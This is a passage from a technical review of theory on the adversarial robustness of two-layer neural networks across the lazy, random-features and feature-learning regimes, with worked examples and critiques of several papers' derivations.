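An earlier result seems to conflict with the theorem. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that adversarial training of a wide two-layer network finds weights near the start with a low robust training loss, which is the loss on training inputs under the attack used in training. The proof assumes that the tangent kernel's function space contains a robust classifier, a function whose output is close to the correct label everywhere an attacker can move each training input. If it does, a wide enough network has weights within some distance R of its starting weights that do almost as well, and R does not depend on the width.

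Wang and colleagues object that Gao and colleagues assume, without proof, that the robust classifier exists. They suggest that this assumption may be false, ignoring "potentially unimportant" differences such as the smooth activation and the tied output weights. They also point out that Gao and colleagues bound only the training error under attack, while Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns test error.

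The tied weights matter, however, because they are the paired start that removes f₀. The distance R can also be much larger than a constant C₀, and Gao and colleagues warn that their argument can make it exponential in the dimension. The assumption holds for any kernel that can approximate all continuous functions, as long as the regions an attacker can reach from samples with different labels do not touch. Some continuous function then takes the correct value on every region. Distinguishing training error from test error does not settle the matter, because the theorem of Wang and colleagues holds for any given input, including a training input.

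In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) proved that robust networks can also exist near an unpaired start if the training inputs are far enough apart relative to the largest perturbation the attacker can make. They also showed that adversarial training finds such networks. Their output weights have size k^(−1/3), so the initial output shrinks as the network gets wider. When their network is rescaled so that its first-layer weights match those of Wang and colleagues, each neuron can move up to a distance of order k^(−1/6), which is k^(1/3) times as far as Wang and colleagues' theorem allows.

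*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) extended the positive results to test error. It multiplies the network's output by a factor ρ that shrinks like n^(−1/6). As n grows, adversarial training with early stopping reaches the lowest adversarial risk achievable by any function under logistic loss, if training uses the strongest possible attacks. Scaling the output by ρ alone changes no predictions. It helps because the weights must move 1/ρ times as far to produce the same output, so the learned part can outweigh f₀ while the network stays close to its linearization.

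## One target learned in the lazy, intermediate and rich regimes

A trained network can be sensitive because it has fitted noise, because part of its random initial function remains, or because the pattern it has learned is steep. Dohmatob and Bietti remove the first cause by giving a two-layer network unlimited data, then compare how steep it becomes when it learns the same target in different regimes.

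The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, so their norm is about √d. The target is

f\*(x) = xᵀBx − tr B,

where B is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, and subtracting its trace makes the average output zero. The number of neurons k grows in proportion to d. Most of the results use the quadratic activation t². The test errors in this setting come from Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, and Dohmatob and Bietti add the gradients.

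With unlimited data, the training error equals the expected error. Independent label noise of variance ζ² adds ζ² to the expected squared error of every function, so memorization is impossible and the noise does not change which function fits best. The lower bounds that grow with √n therefore do not apply here. Any sensitivity must come from the target, the functions that the model can represent, or the starting weights.

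Dohmatob and Bietti measure both error and steepness relative to the target. The relative error is the expected squared error divided by the target's variance, so a model that always outputs 0 has a relative error of 1. The relative sensitivity is the model's mean-square gradient divided by the target's. It is a ratio of squares: a value of 0.25 means that the model's gradients are typically half as long as the target's. (The Lipschitz constant would be no use here, because a quadratic function gets steeper without limit far from the origin.)

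### Why relative error and relative sensitivity sum to 1

In several regimes, Dohmatob and Bietti find that the relative error and the relative sensitivity sum to 1, which follows from Pythagoras' theorem. They describe this as a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, and call it surprising that the tradeoff exists even with unlimited data.

Any quadratic form with average zero can be written as xᵀMx − tr M for a symmetric matrix M. For standard Gaussian inputs its variance is 2‖M‖², where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm. Its gradient is 2Mx, with a mean square of 4‖M‖². Both quantities are multiples of the same squared norm, so

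relative error = ‖B − M‖² / ‖B‖²

relative sensitivity = ‖M‖² / ‖B‖².

Least squares picks the matrix M closest to B among those the model can represent. If the model can represent every positive multiple of M, then B − M must be perpendicular to M, since otherwise rescaling M would bring it closer to B. By the Pythagorean theorem, ‖M‖² + ‖B − M‖² = ‖B‖², and dividing by ‖B‖² gives the rule.

In other words, a least-squares fit is exactly as steep as the part of the target it has learned. This is a much weaker statement than it may seem, because a model that isn't a least-squares fit can do better on the sum. Multiplying a perfect model by 0.9 gives a relative error of 0.01 and a relative sensitivity of 0.81, for a total of 0.82. What every function must satisfy is the triangle inequality,

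√(relative error) + √(relative sensitivity) ≥ 1,

under which a small loss of accuracy can buy a fairly large reduction in steepness. This inequality also holds for functions that are not quadratic. For Gaussian inputs, a function's polynomial component of degree l contributes l times its variance to the mean-square gradient, so components of other degrees only add to both terms.

The sum rule doesn't hold for an untrained network either. Its random matrix M is independent of B, so the network's relative error is on average 1 plus its relative sensitivity.

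### Full training

In the rich regime, the network is f(x) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)² + c. The output weights stay at 1, and training adjusts the first-layer weights and the constant c. The network's matrix is M = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, which has at most k nonzero eigenvalues.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent with very small steps and a fresh sample at each step reaches the lowest error possible for such a network. The loss is not convex, but at every stationary point short of the optimum some direction curves downward, so training doesn't get stuck. The best M keeps the k largest eigenvalues of B, with their eigenvectors, and drops the others. The relative sensitivity is therefore

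(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

with the eigenvalues λᵢ of B in decreasing order. Once k reaches d, the network equals the target and the ratio is 1. A narrower network is less steep than the target only because it has missed some of the target's directions.

Dohmatob and Bietti also consider an attacker who must use the same perturbation for all inputs. For a quadratic function, the most effective such perturbation of length δ produces a root-mean-square change in the output of 2δ times the largest eigenvalue of M. Full training learns the largest eigenvalue first, so even a network with one neuron is as vulnerable to this attack as the target is, however small the network's relative sensitivity.

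### Random features and their alignment with the target

For the random-features model, Dohmatob and Bietti draw the first-layer weights wⱼ from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Γ has trace 1. They use the activation t² − 1 and train only the output weights bⱼ, which gives the matrix M = Σⱼ bⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ.

Each wⱼwⱼᵀ equals Γ on average. With many neurons per dimension, but far fewer than d², the best fit is close to a multiple of Γ. The model then captures only the part of B that lies along Γ. The alignment

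α = tr(BΓ) / (‖B‖‖Γ‖)

is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. In this limit the relative sensitivity is α² and the relative error is 1 − α². Only weights with Γ proportional to B can learn the whole target, and the model is then as steep as the target. Poorly aligned weights give a flatter model because they learn less.

At finite width, the test error that Ghorbani and colleagues derived and the sum rule together give a relative sensitivity of

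α² · k‖Γ‖² / (1 + k‖Γ‖²).

For weights spread evenly over all directions, Γ = I/d and k‖Γ‖² is k/d. Dohmatob and Bietti's general theorem for random features gives the same value, but their simplified formula for the quadratic activation does not. With B = I and k = 2d, the simplified formula gives 0.25, although a relative error of 1/3 requires 0.67. Dohmatob and Bietti dropped one of the general formula's two terms when deriving the simplified one, and 1/k became 2/k.

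For other activations, the sum rule holds only in the limit of many neurons per dimension. At finite width, the fit contains non-quadratic components that change the ratio of gradient to variance. For example, when the activation is the absolute value minus its mean, again with B = I, Γ = I/d and k = 2d, the general theorem gives a relative sensitivity of 0.72 and a relative error of 0.36, which sum to 1.09.

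### The tangent kernel

The tangent-kernel model with the activation t² and a zero initial function has the matrix

M = Σⱼ (wⱼcⱼᵀ + cⱼwⱼᵀ),

where the vectors cⱼ are trainable. When k is at least d, the weight vectors span the whole space and the model can represent every quadratic form. With fewer neurons, it misses only the part of B that acts entirely within the d − k directions perpendicular to all the weight vectors. For evenly spread weights, Ghorbani and colleagues show that the expected relative error is

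(1 − ρ)²(1 − β) + (1 − ρ)β, with ρ = k/d and β = tr(B)² / (d‖B‖²),

for ρ up to 1, and zero beyond that. The number β is 1 when all eigenvalues of B are equal, and smaller the more they differ.

By the sum rule, the relative sensitivity is 1 minus this expression. Dohmatob and Bietti state a different formula, and when k < d the two agree only if B is a multiple of the identity. They use a solution that captures only half of the target's interaction between the directions the weights span and the directions they miss. This solution is optimal when k ≥ d, but in a narrower network least squares captures the whole interaction. For β = 1/2 and k = d/2, their formula gives 0.44, while the least-squares fit has a relative error of 0.375 and a relative sensitivity of 0.625.

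Their conclusion that the tangent-kernel model is never steeper than the target still stands, because a projection of B is never longer than B.

### What happens to the initial function

The intermediate case is a lazy network that keeps its random initial function,

f₀(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ (wⱼ·x)²,

with output weights aⱼ of variance 1/k. Training adds a tangent-kernel correction to f₀. According to Dohmatob and Bietti's theorem, keeping f₀ has no effect on the average test error but adds the whole sensitivity of f₀ to that of the trained model. Random starting weights would then make a lazy network more sensitive even with unlimited data.

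With a complete least-squares fit, however, the trained function is the same with or without the initial function f₀. The correction has the form 2Σⱼ (cⱼ·x)(wⱼ·x), which equals −f₀ when cⱼ = −aⱼwⱼ/2. The model can therefore cancel f₀ and fit the target as though it had started from zero, and the least-squares solution does so because it is the best available fit.

The extra term appears because the proof in the appendix computes the gradient of the correction alone, without adding f₀ back. The correction has to fit f\* − f₀, and f₀ is independent of the target, so on average the mean-square gradients of the two fitted parts add up. In the full model, f₀ cancels the second part. The theorem therefore describes the steepness of the correction, at least for targets proportional to the identity, and not that of the trained network.

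Elsewhere in the same appendix, Dohmatob and Bietti reach the right conclusion for random features. Without a penalty, the output weights after training don't depend on where they started. With a ridge penalty on the change in the weights, which they use as a stand-in for early stopping, part of the starting weights remains and raises both the error and the mean-square gradient on average. An infinite penalty leaves the network untrained. Early stopping therefore keeps a model from fitting noise but also preserves more of a random initial function. A finite training set also preserves some of f₀, even when training runs to the end.

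Cancelling f₀ is also harder for a real network than for its linearization. If k is well below d, the smallest weight change that cancels f₀ in the linearization moves every weight vector about halfway to the origin, which is too far for the network to remain lazy. The linearized output then falls to zero, but the actual output, which is quadratic in the weights, falls only to a quarter of its starting value.

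When f₀ remains, its effect depends on the scale of the target. The matrix of f₀ has a norm of about 1, so f₀'s relative sensitivity is about 1/‖B‖². Dohmatob and Bietti conclude that full training makes a random network steeper if ‖B‖ is larger than about 1 and less steep if it is smaller.

For the identity-matrix target, complete fits give these values, with evenly spread random weights in the first three rows:

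| Model | Error, k = d/2 | Sensitivity, k = d/2 | Error, k = 2d | Sensitivity, k = 2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Tangent kernel, zero start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Tangent kernel, initial function kept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully trained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Full training has no advantage over the tangent kernel here. All directions of the target are equally important, so a random half of them is as good as any other half. The identity is also an unusual target because it equals ‖x‖² − d and so depends only on the length of the input.

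### Simulations

Dohmatob and Bietti tested their formulas with d = 450, widths from 10 to 1500 and a million training samples in place of unlimited data. A quadratic form in 450 variables has 101,475 coefficients, so they had about ten noiseless samples per coefficient, more than enough to determine the target.

For random features, they compared evenly spread weights with weights whose covariance was proportional to B. The measured errors and sensitivities followed the predicted curves toward 1 − α² and α².

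For the lazy network, they used an identity target at two scales. With B = I/√d, which they call a small initialization, f₀ is about as steep as the target. With B = I/d, the large initialization, the mean-square gradient of f₀ is about 450 times the target's. They report that the large initialization made the network much less robust, as their theorem predicts, but left the test error unchanged. These results are hard to reconcile if both were measured on the whole trained function, because any part of f₀ that remains after training is independent of the target and raises the relative error as much as the relative sensitivity. The reported sensitivity is therefore probably that of only the correction that training adds to f₀.

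Ghorbani and colleagues also simulated a less uniform target, again with d = 450. They drew the eigenvalues of B from an exponential distribution, for which β is about 1/2, and varied the width from 45 to 4500. The test errors agreed closely with their formulas. They did not measure gradients, but the sensitivities follow from the sum rule because the activations were quadratic. At k = d/2, the fully trained network has a relative error of 0.03 and a relative sensitivity of 0.97, compared with 0.375 and 0.625 for the tangent-kernel model, which is limited to random directions.

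They also studied a classification task, and there the sum rule fails. Two equally common classes with labels +1 and −1 have Gaussian inputs with the same mean and slightly different covariances. When the average covariance is the identity, a short calculation gives the best quadratic fit with expected squared error e a mean-square gradient of about

2e(1 − e).

For a quadratic target with variance 1, the corresponding value is 2(1 − e). In the classification task, steepness rises as the error falls from 1 to 1/2, then declines as the error falls further. A model that uses more of the differences between the classes can separate them with a gentler slope. In the simulated task, a quadratic network can reach an error of about 0.45 at best, which is just past the turning point.

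### Is a model vulnerable if it is only as steep as its target?

The target itself is not robust by the standard of Bombari and colleagues, which requires a model's sensitivity to stay bounded as d grows. A quadratic target with variance 1 has a mean-square gradient of 2, so its typical gradient is √2. Multiplying this by the input norm, √d, gives a sensitivity of √(2d), or 30 for d = 450. A perturbation of length 0.7, about 3% of the input's length, can change the correct answer by 1.

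Dohmatob and Bietti's measure approximates an adversarial risk that compares the model's output on the perturbed input with the target's value on the original input. Even a perfect model makes errors under this definition, because its output changes with the target's when the attacker moves the input. The definition is reasonable if the original answer should still count as correct, as with an image that has changed too little for a person to notice. If the perturbation changes the correct answer, a model that kept its original output would be wrong.

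To separate the two cases, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, define a consistent attack as one that changes the model's decision but leaves the target's score unchanged. Donhauser and colleagues had imposed the same restriction on their attacker in noiseless regression. For a linear target with weight vector w\*, a consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to w\*. If the model has weight vector w, a consistent attack of length at most ε exists at an input x exactly when

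ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|,

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to w\*. For an unrestricted attack, the whole norm ‖w‖ takes the place of ‖w⊥‖.

For Gaussian inputs of norm about 1 in 1000 dimensions and perturbations of length 0.05, an unrestricted attack can change a linear classifier's decision at 89% of inputs, even if the classifier is identical to the target. A consistent attack can't change any decision when the two are identical. If the cosine of the angle between w and w\* is 0.99, consistent attacks exist at 18% of inputs, and if it is 0.9, at 51%.

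The same idea applies to the quadratic target. To first order, a small perturbation of x leaves f\* unchanged if it is perpendicular to Bx. Only the part of the model's gradient perpendicular to Bx is then useful to the attacker. In high dimension, when no few eigenvalues dominate B, the mean square of this part relative to the target's mean-square gradient is close to

‖M‖²/‖B‖² − (tr(MB))²/‖B‖⁴.

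For a least-squares fit, tr(MB) = ‖M‖², so this equals s(1 − s), where s is the relative sensitivity and, by the sum rule, 1 − s is the relative error. The product is zero when the model has learned none or all of the target, and largest when it has learned half.

With this measure, the ranking of the regimes changes. For the target with exponential eigenvalues and k = d/2, the values are:

| Model | Relative error | Relative sensitivity | Part that leaves the target unchanged |
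|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, evenly spread | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| Random features, aligned with B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Tangent kernel | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.234 |
| Fully trained | 0.033 | 0.967 | 0.032 |

The fully trained network is the steepest of the four, but almost all of its steepness comes from the target itself. An attacker who must leave the correct answer unchanged can therefore change this network's output the least. Evenly spread random features look the most robust in the third column mainly because they have learned so little.

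Models trained on finite data remain somewhat vulnerable to consistent attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues note that when the target's weights have no special structure, such as sparsity, even the best possible estimator is not perfectly aligned with the target at any fixed ratio of samples to dimensions. As this ratio grows, the error under consistent attacks falls faster than the error under unrestricted attacks.

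They also find that the effect of extra features depends on what counts as an error. Their model behaves like random features in high dimension, and they trained it adversarially with the best penalty and attack size. As they added features over a moderate range, the share of inputs that the model misclassified under consistent attack fell, including those it misclassified without any attack. The share that it misclassified only under attack stayed nearly constant or rose slightly. With extremely many features, both trends reverse. A trained two-layer ReLU network showed the same trends over the moderate range, although the theory does not cover feature learning.

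## Feature learning on finite data

A network fully trained on unlimited data is no steeper than its target. When data is finite, many networks fit the training set, and training in the rich regime reaches a different one than training in the lazy regime. For two-layer ReLU classifiers, several theorems show that small perturbations can still change the predictions of the network reached by rich training. These theorems apply even when the labels contain no noise, the classes are far apart, and another network of the same size would withstand much larger perturbations.

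### Where training with a classification loss ends

These theorems use the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)) or the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), with labels y of +1 or −1. Neither loss ever reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after the network classifies every sample correctly. Only their direction converges. By a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, gradient flow converges to a direction that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) of the problem

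minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every sample i,

where θ contains all the weights and biases. This is called margin maximization. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints also put the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples. For a two-layer network, small weights do not guarantee this distance. The limit may not even be a local minimum of the problem, since the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

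The conditions give every neuron's weight vector the form

wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) xᵢ,

where bⱼ is the neuron's bias and each λᵢ is at least zero, and positive only for samples with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1. The starting weights do not appear in this formula, because they become negligible as the learned part grows. Training to the limit thus removes the random initial function that lazy training partly preserves.

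### An example with 100 clusters

Suppose the inputs form 100 tight clusters around perpendicular centres μⱼ of norm 1, and that 50 clusters have the label +1 and 50 have −1. Let s₊ be the sum of the positive centres and s₋ the sum of the negative ones. The network

max(s₊·x, 0) − max(s₋·x, 0)

outputs +1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one. It has only two distinct neurons, each pointing along the average direction of one class.

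The signed sum u = s₊ − s₋ has length √100 = 10. If an attacker moves a positive sample a distance t along −u, the first term falls by 5t and the second rises by 5t. The output is then 1 − 10t, which reaches zero at t = 0.1. A step of the same length along +u flips the negative samples, so one short vector, added or subtracted depending on the class, flips every prediction. For m clusters, the length of this vector is 1/√m.

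Two other networks give the same outputs at the centres but use one neuron per cluster. The table compares the three networks, with the weights balanced between the layers to minimise ½‖θ‖².

| Network | ½‖θ‖² | Shortest perturbation that reverses a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, as above | 14 | 0.10 |
| Σⱼ yⱼ max(μⱼ·x, 0) | 100 | 0.14 |
| Σⱼ yⱼ max(2μⱼ·x − 1, 0) | 224 | 0.71 |

The averaging network has the smallest weights because the sum of 50 perpendicular unit vectors has length only √50 ≈ 7.1. A single neuron can handle all 50 clusters with weights of that size, while separate neurons need weights of size at least 1 each.

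A separate neuron for each centre is not enough for robustness. In the middle row, a sample at its centre lies on the threshold of the other 99 neurons, so a small perturbation spread over the 50 negative directions activates all 50 negative neurons. The biases in the last network keep each neuron inactive until the input has moved halfway to that neuron's centre. This network's value of 0.71 is half the distance between two centres, and no classifier can do better at every centre.

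### Theorems for trained networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved a result of this kind in which each training sample acts as its own cluster. If the n inputs are nearly perpendicular and each label makes up a constant share of the samples, then a perturbation of order 1/√n along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ flips the prediction at every training sample, in every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width. Yet if the inner product of any two inputs is at most c in absolute value, some network with n neurons withstands every perturbation of length up to (1 − c)/4.

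Let u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Since the inputs are nearly perpendicular, yᵢxᵢ·u is close to 1 for every i. The formula for wⱼ then implies that every neuron with a positive output weight has a nonnegative inner product with u, and every neuron with a negative output weight has a nonpositive one. Moving a sample against u therefore lowers the input to all positive neurons and raises the input to all negative ones. Some negative neurons may be inactive at first, so the first part of the step brings them to their thresholds and the rest lowers the output. The negative neurons cannot respond too weakly, because the network could not output −1 on the negative samples without them.

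The theorem requires the inner products between different samples to be small in total, which severely limits n. In 1000 dimensions, this condition typically holds for only about five random inputs. Vardi and colleagues found the same effect with far more samples when they trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs with coin-flip labels, in 100 to 1000 dimensions. A perturbation in the predicted direction, much shorter than the inputs, flipped the classification of every sample on the margin (those with outputs within 10% of the smallest). These made up at least 92% of the training samples. With n = d, changing the width from 100 to 8000 neurons made almost no difference.

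Those experiments fit noise, and the linear interpolator gives the rate 1/√n for coin-flip labels. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed the noise. Its inputs come from m Gaussian clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. With at least m(ln d)² training samples, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but a perturbation of order 1/√m along the signed sum of the centres flips nearly all of those predictions. Another two-layer network with at least m neurons withstands perturbations of length 1/8.

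The size of the perturbation depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of samples. With 10,000 samples in 25 clusters, it is of order 0.2. If the 10,000 labels were random and the linear model could fit them all, the perturbation would be about 0.01 or less. More samples from the same clusters do not make the network more sensitive because they add no new directions for it to combine, whereas every noisy label adds a direction in the kernel results.

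The same vector works on all inputs and on every network that training might reach, regardless of width or starting weights. Similarly, in practice, one perturbation often fools a model on many images and also fools other models. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training sample withstands perturbations of constant length, so the sensitivity is not inherent in the data.

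The theorem's assumptions are strict. If samples lie about as far from their cluster's centre as the centre lies from the origin, the theorem requires about 1.4 million dimensions even for two clusters.

### Averaging in finite time

A network reaches the KKT conditions only in the limit. To get close, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) measured how slow ordinary gradient descent is for a network with two ReLU neurons and two training inputs, −1 and +1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, and training converges to it. But from almost every start, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the distance left after a million steps would take about a trillion steps.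 The rate is this slow because the distance is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while its denominator grows like ln t.

A theorem about the limit could therefore have little bearing on networks that people actually train. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers finite training times for clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. It analyses gradient descent that starts from very small weights and trains only the first layer. After a number of steps of order one over the learning rate, and for a very long time afterwards, every neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. The network is then almost perfectly accurate on new inputs, but perturbations of order 1/√m reduce its accuracy to nearly zero. Stopping early within this period does not make the network more robust, although early stopping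 does help when label noise causes the sensitivity. The proof requires d to be at least of order m¹⁰, which is about 10 billion for 10 clusters, ignoring the constant.

Averaging is possible here because the class average gives every cluster the correct label. In regression, training may not settle on an average. Simsek et al. (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, study targets that depend on several directions of the input. When those directions are perpendicular, the solution that averages them is a saddle point, which training can leave. It becomes a minimum only when the inner products between the directions exceed a threshold, which is lower when there are more directions.

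### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace ReLU by a polynomial version in which neuron j computes

max(wⱼ·x, 0)ᵖ / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is ReLU. A larger p makes the output much smaller when the input points away from the neuron's weight vector.

When the starting weights are very small, neurons change direction before they grow. A neuron with a positive output weight first turns toward a weighted sum of the centres it responds to, with negative centres subtracted. Each centre's coefficient in this sum is proportional to the cosine of its angle with wⱼ, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with two positive centres. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the neuron turns toward their average. With p = 3, the nearer centre pulls four times as hard, and the neuron turns toward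 it. With p = 2, the combined pull of the positive centres is parallel to the neuron's own component in their span, so the neuron favours none of them.

A network that has learned the separate centres in this way computes Σⱼ yⱼ max(μⱼ·x, 0)ᵖ. For p of at least 2 and tight clusters, Min and Vidal prove that it withstands perturbations of almost √2/2 ≈ 0.71, compared with 1/√m for the averaging network. The power p replaces the biases of the robust network in the table by shrinking small responses. For example, cubing reduces a response of 0.1 to 0.001.

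In 2024 Min and Vidal conjectured that training reaches these two functions. In their simulations with 10 clusters in 1000 dimensions, the trained network came close to the averaging network for p = 1 and to the separated one for p = 3. Li and colleagues then proved the conjecture for ReLU in their own setting, with fixed output weights. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for such clusters without adversarial examples in training.

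The 2024 paper also tested the activation on real images. One task was to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, so that each digit forms a natural cluster. Another grouped the 256 categories of Caltech256 into 10 arbitrary classes, with features from a pretrained network as inputs. In both, a larger p made the network more robust without lowering its accuracy on unperturbed images. On MNIST the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory only partly explains the gain in robustness. Min and Vidal suspect the gain comes from hidden features that vary in more directions. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cluster structure to build classifiers with guaranteed robustness.

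### Giving the network finer labels

Li and colleagues keep ReLU and change the labels instead. They train a network without biases to predict which cluster an input belongs to. The network converts its outputs to probabilities with the softmax function, whose exponentials suppress small responses. To classify an input, they add up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. They prove that, with this training, each neuron learns a single centre and the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of constant length.

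Finer labels do not guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues construct a network whose neuron for cluster j points along μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in that cluster's class. The network has almost no training loss on the finer labels and near-perfect accuracy, but a perturbation of order 1/√m still makes it misclassify. Training on finer labels works because gradient descent from small weights does not end at this network.

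Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using either all ten classes or two merged classes (even and odd digits for MNIST, the first five and last five categories for CIFAR-10). On both datasets, the networks trained on ten classes were more accurate under attack on the two-class task than those trained on two. This agrees with the theory, but ten-class labels also contain more information about each image, which might improve robustness in other ways.

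### Adversarial training and weak features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study a different kind of data with noiseless labels. They divide each input into patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the correct class, and many contain a weak one. An attacker can change each coordinate enough to erase the weak features but not the strong ones. Either type of feature is enough to classify unperturbed inputs.

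In their simulation, the strong feature appears in one patch with strength 2, the weak feature appears in 15 patches with strength 1, and the activation is cubic near zero. Early in training, the network learns each feature at a rate that depends on the sum of its cubed strengths across patches, which is 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one. Ordinary training therefore learns mostly the weak feature. As with the averaged clusters, many small contributions add up to a prediction that an attacker can reverse by changing all of them slightly.

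Adversarial training starts the same way. The attack follows the network's gradient, which is small at first. Once the network relies on the weak feature, the attack becomes strong enough to erase it from every patch, and the network stops learning it. The attack can change a coordinate by at most 1.2, so it reduces the strong feature only from 2 to 0.8, and the network keeps learning that feature. In the simulation, accuracy under attack stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then rose.

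According to Li and Li's theorem, the final network withstands every perturbation within the limit, but this seems too broad. An attacker can also add another class's strong feature to all 16 patches. At 1.2 per patch, this adds 19.2 in favor of the wrong class, compared with the 2 in favor of the correct one. The attack used in training only lowers the output for the correct class, so the network never learns to resist this one. The mechanism holds for attacks that only weaken the correct features.

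Li and Li found the same shift from non-robust to robust features when they trained deep networks adversarially on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. They had extracted the "robust" features from another adversarially trained network, so the agreement follows partly from how they defined those features.

### From lazy to rich on the same data

The infinite-width kernels from earlier sections allow a comparison on the 100 clusters between lazy networks and the averaging network, a ReLU network that has learned features. Assume that the samples lie exactly at the centres and that the initial function is zero. A perturbation of about 0.19 along the signed sum is then required to change the ReLU tangent-kernel model's prediction, nearly twice the 0.10 for the averaging network. With the activation t², the tangent-kernel model computes Σⱼ yⱼ(μⱼ·x)², and the required perturbation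 is 0.71, which is the best possible and about seven times that for the averaging network.

A direct test would multiply the network's output by a factor α, as Chizat and colleagues did, and measure accuracy under attack as α decreases and training becomes richer. There appear to be no published results from such a test. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) varies the output scale in two-layer and deep networks, but it studies the geometry of last-layer features. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) relates robustness to the starting weights and the number of training epochs, and finds that robustness and accuracy on unperturbed inputs peak at different numbers of epochs. Changing the starting weights also changes the initial function, so it does not isolate the effect of the regime.

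The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which networks became more robust when their neurons could move farther. The networks started from independent random weights, so moving farther also helped the learned part outweigh the initial function. For ReLU networks with paired neurons, which remove the initial function, the calculation for 100 clusters predicts the opposite trend, with the perturbation needed to flip a prediction falling from about 0.19 toward 0.10 as training becomes richer.
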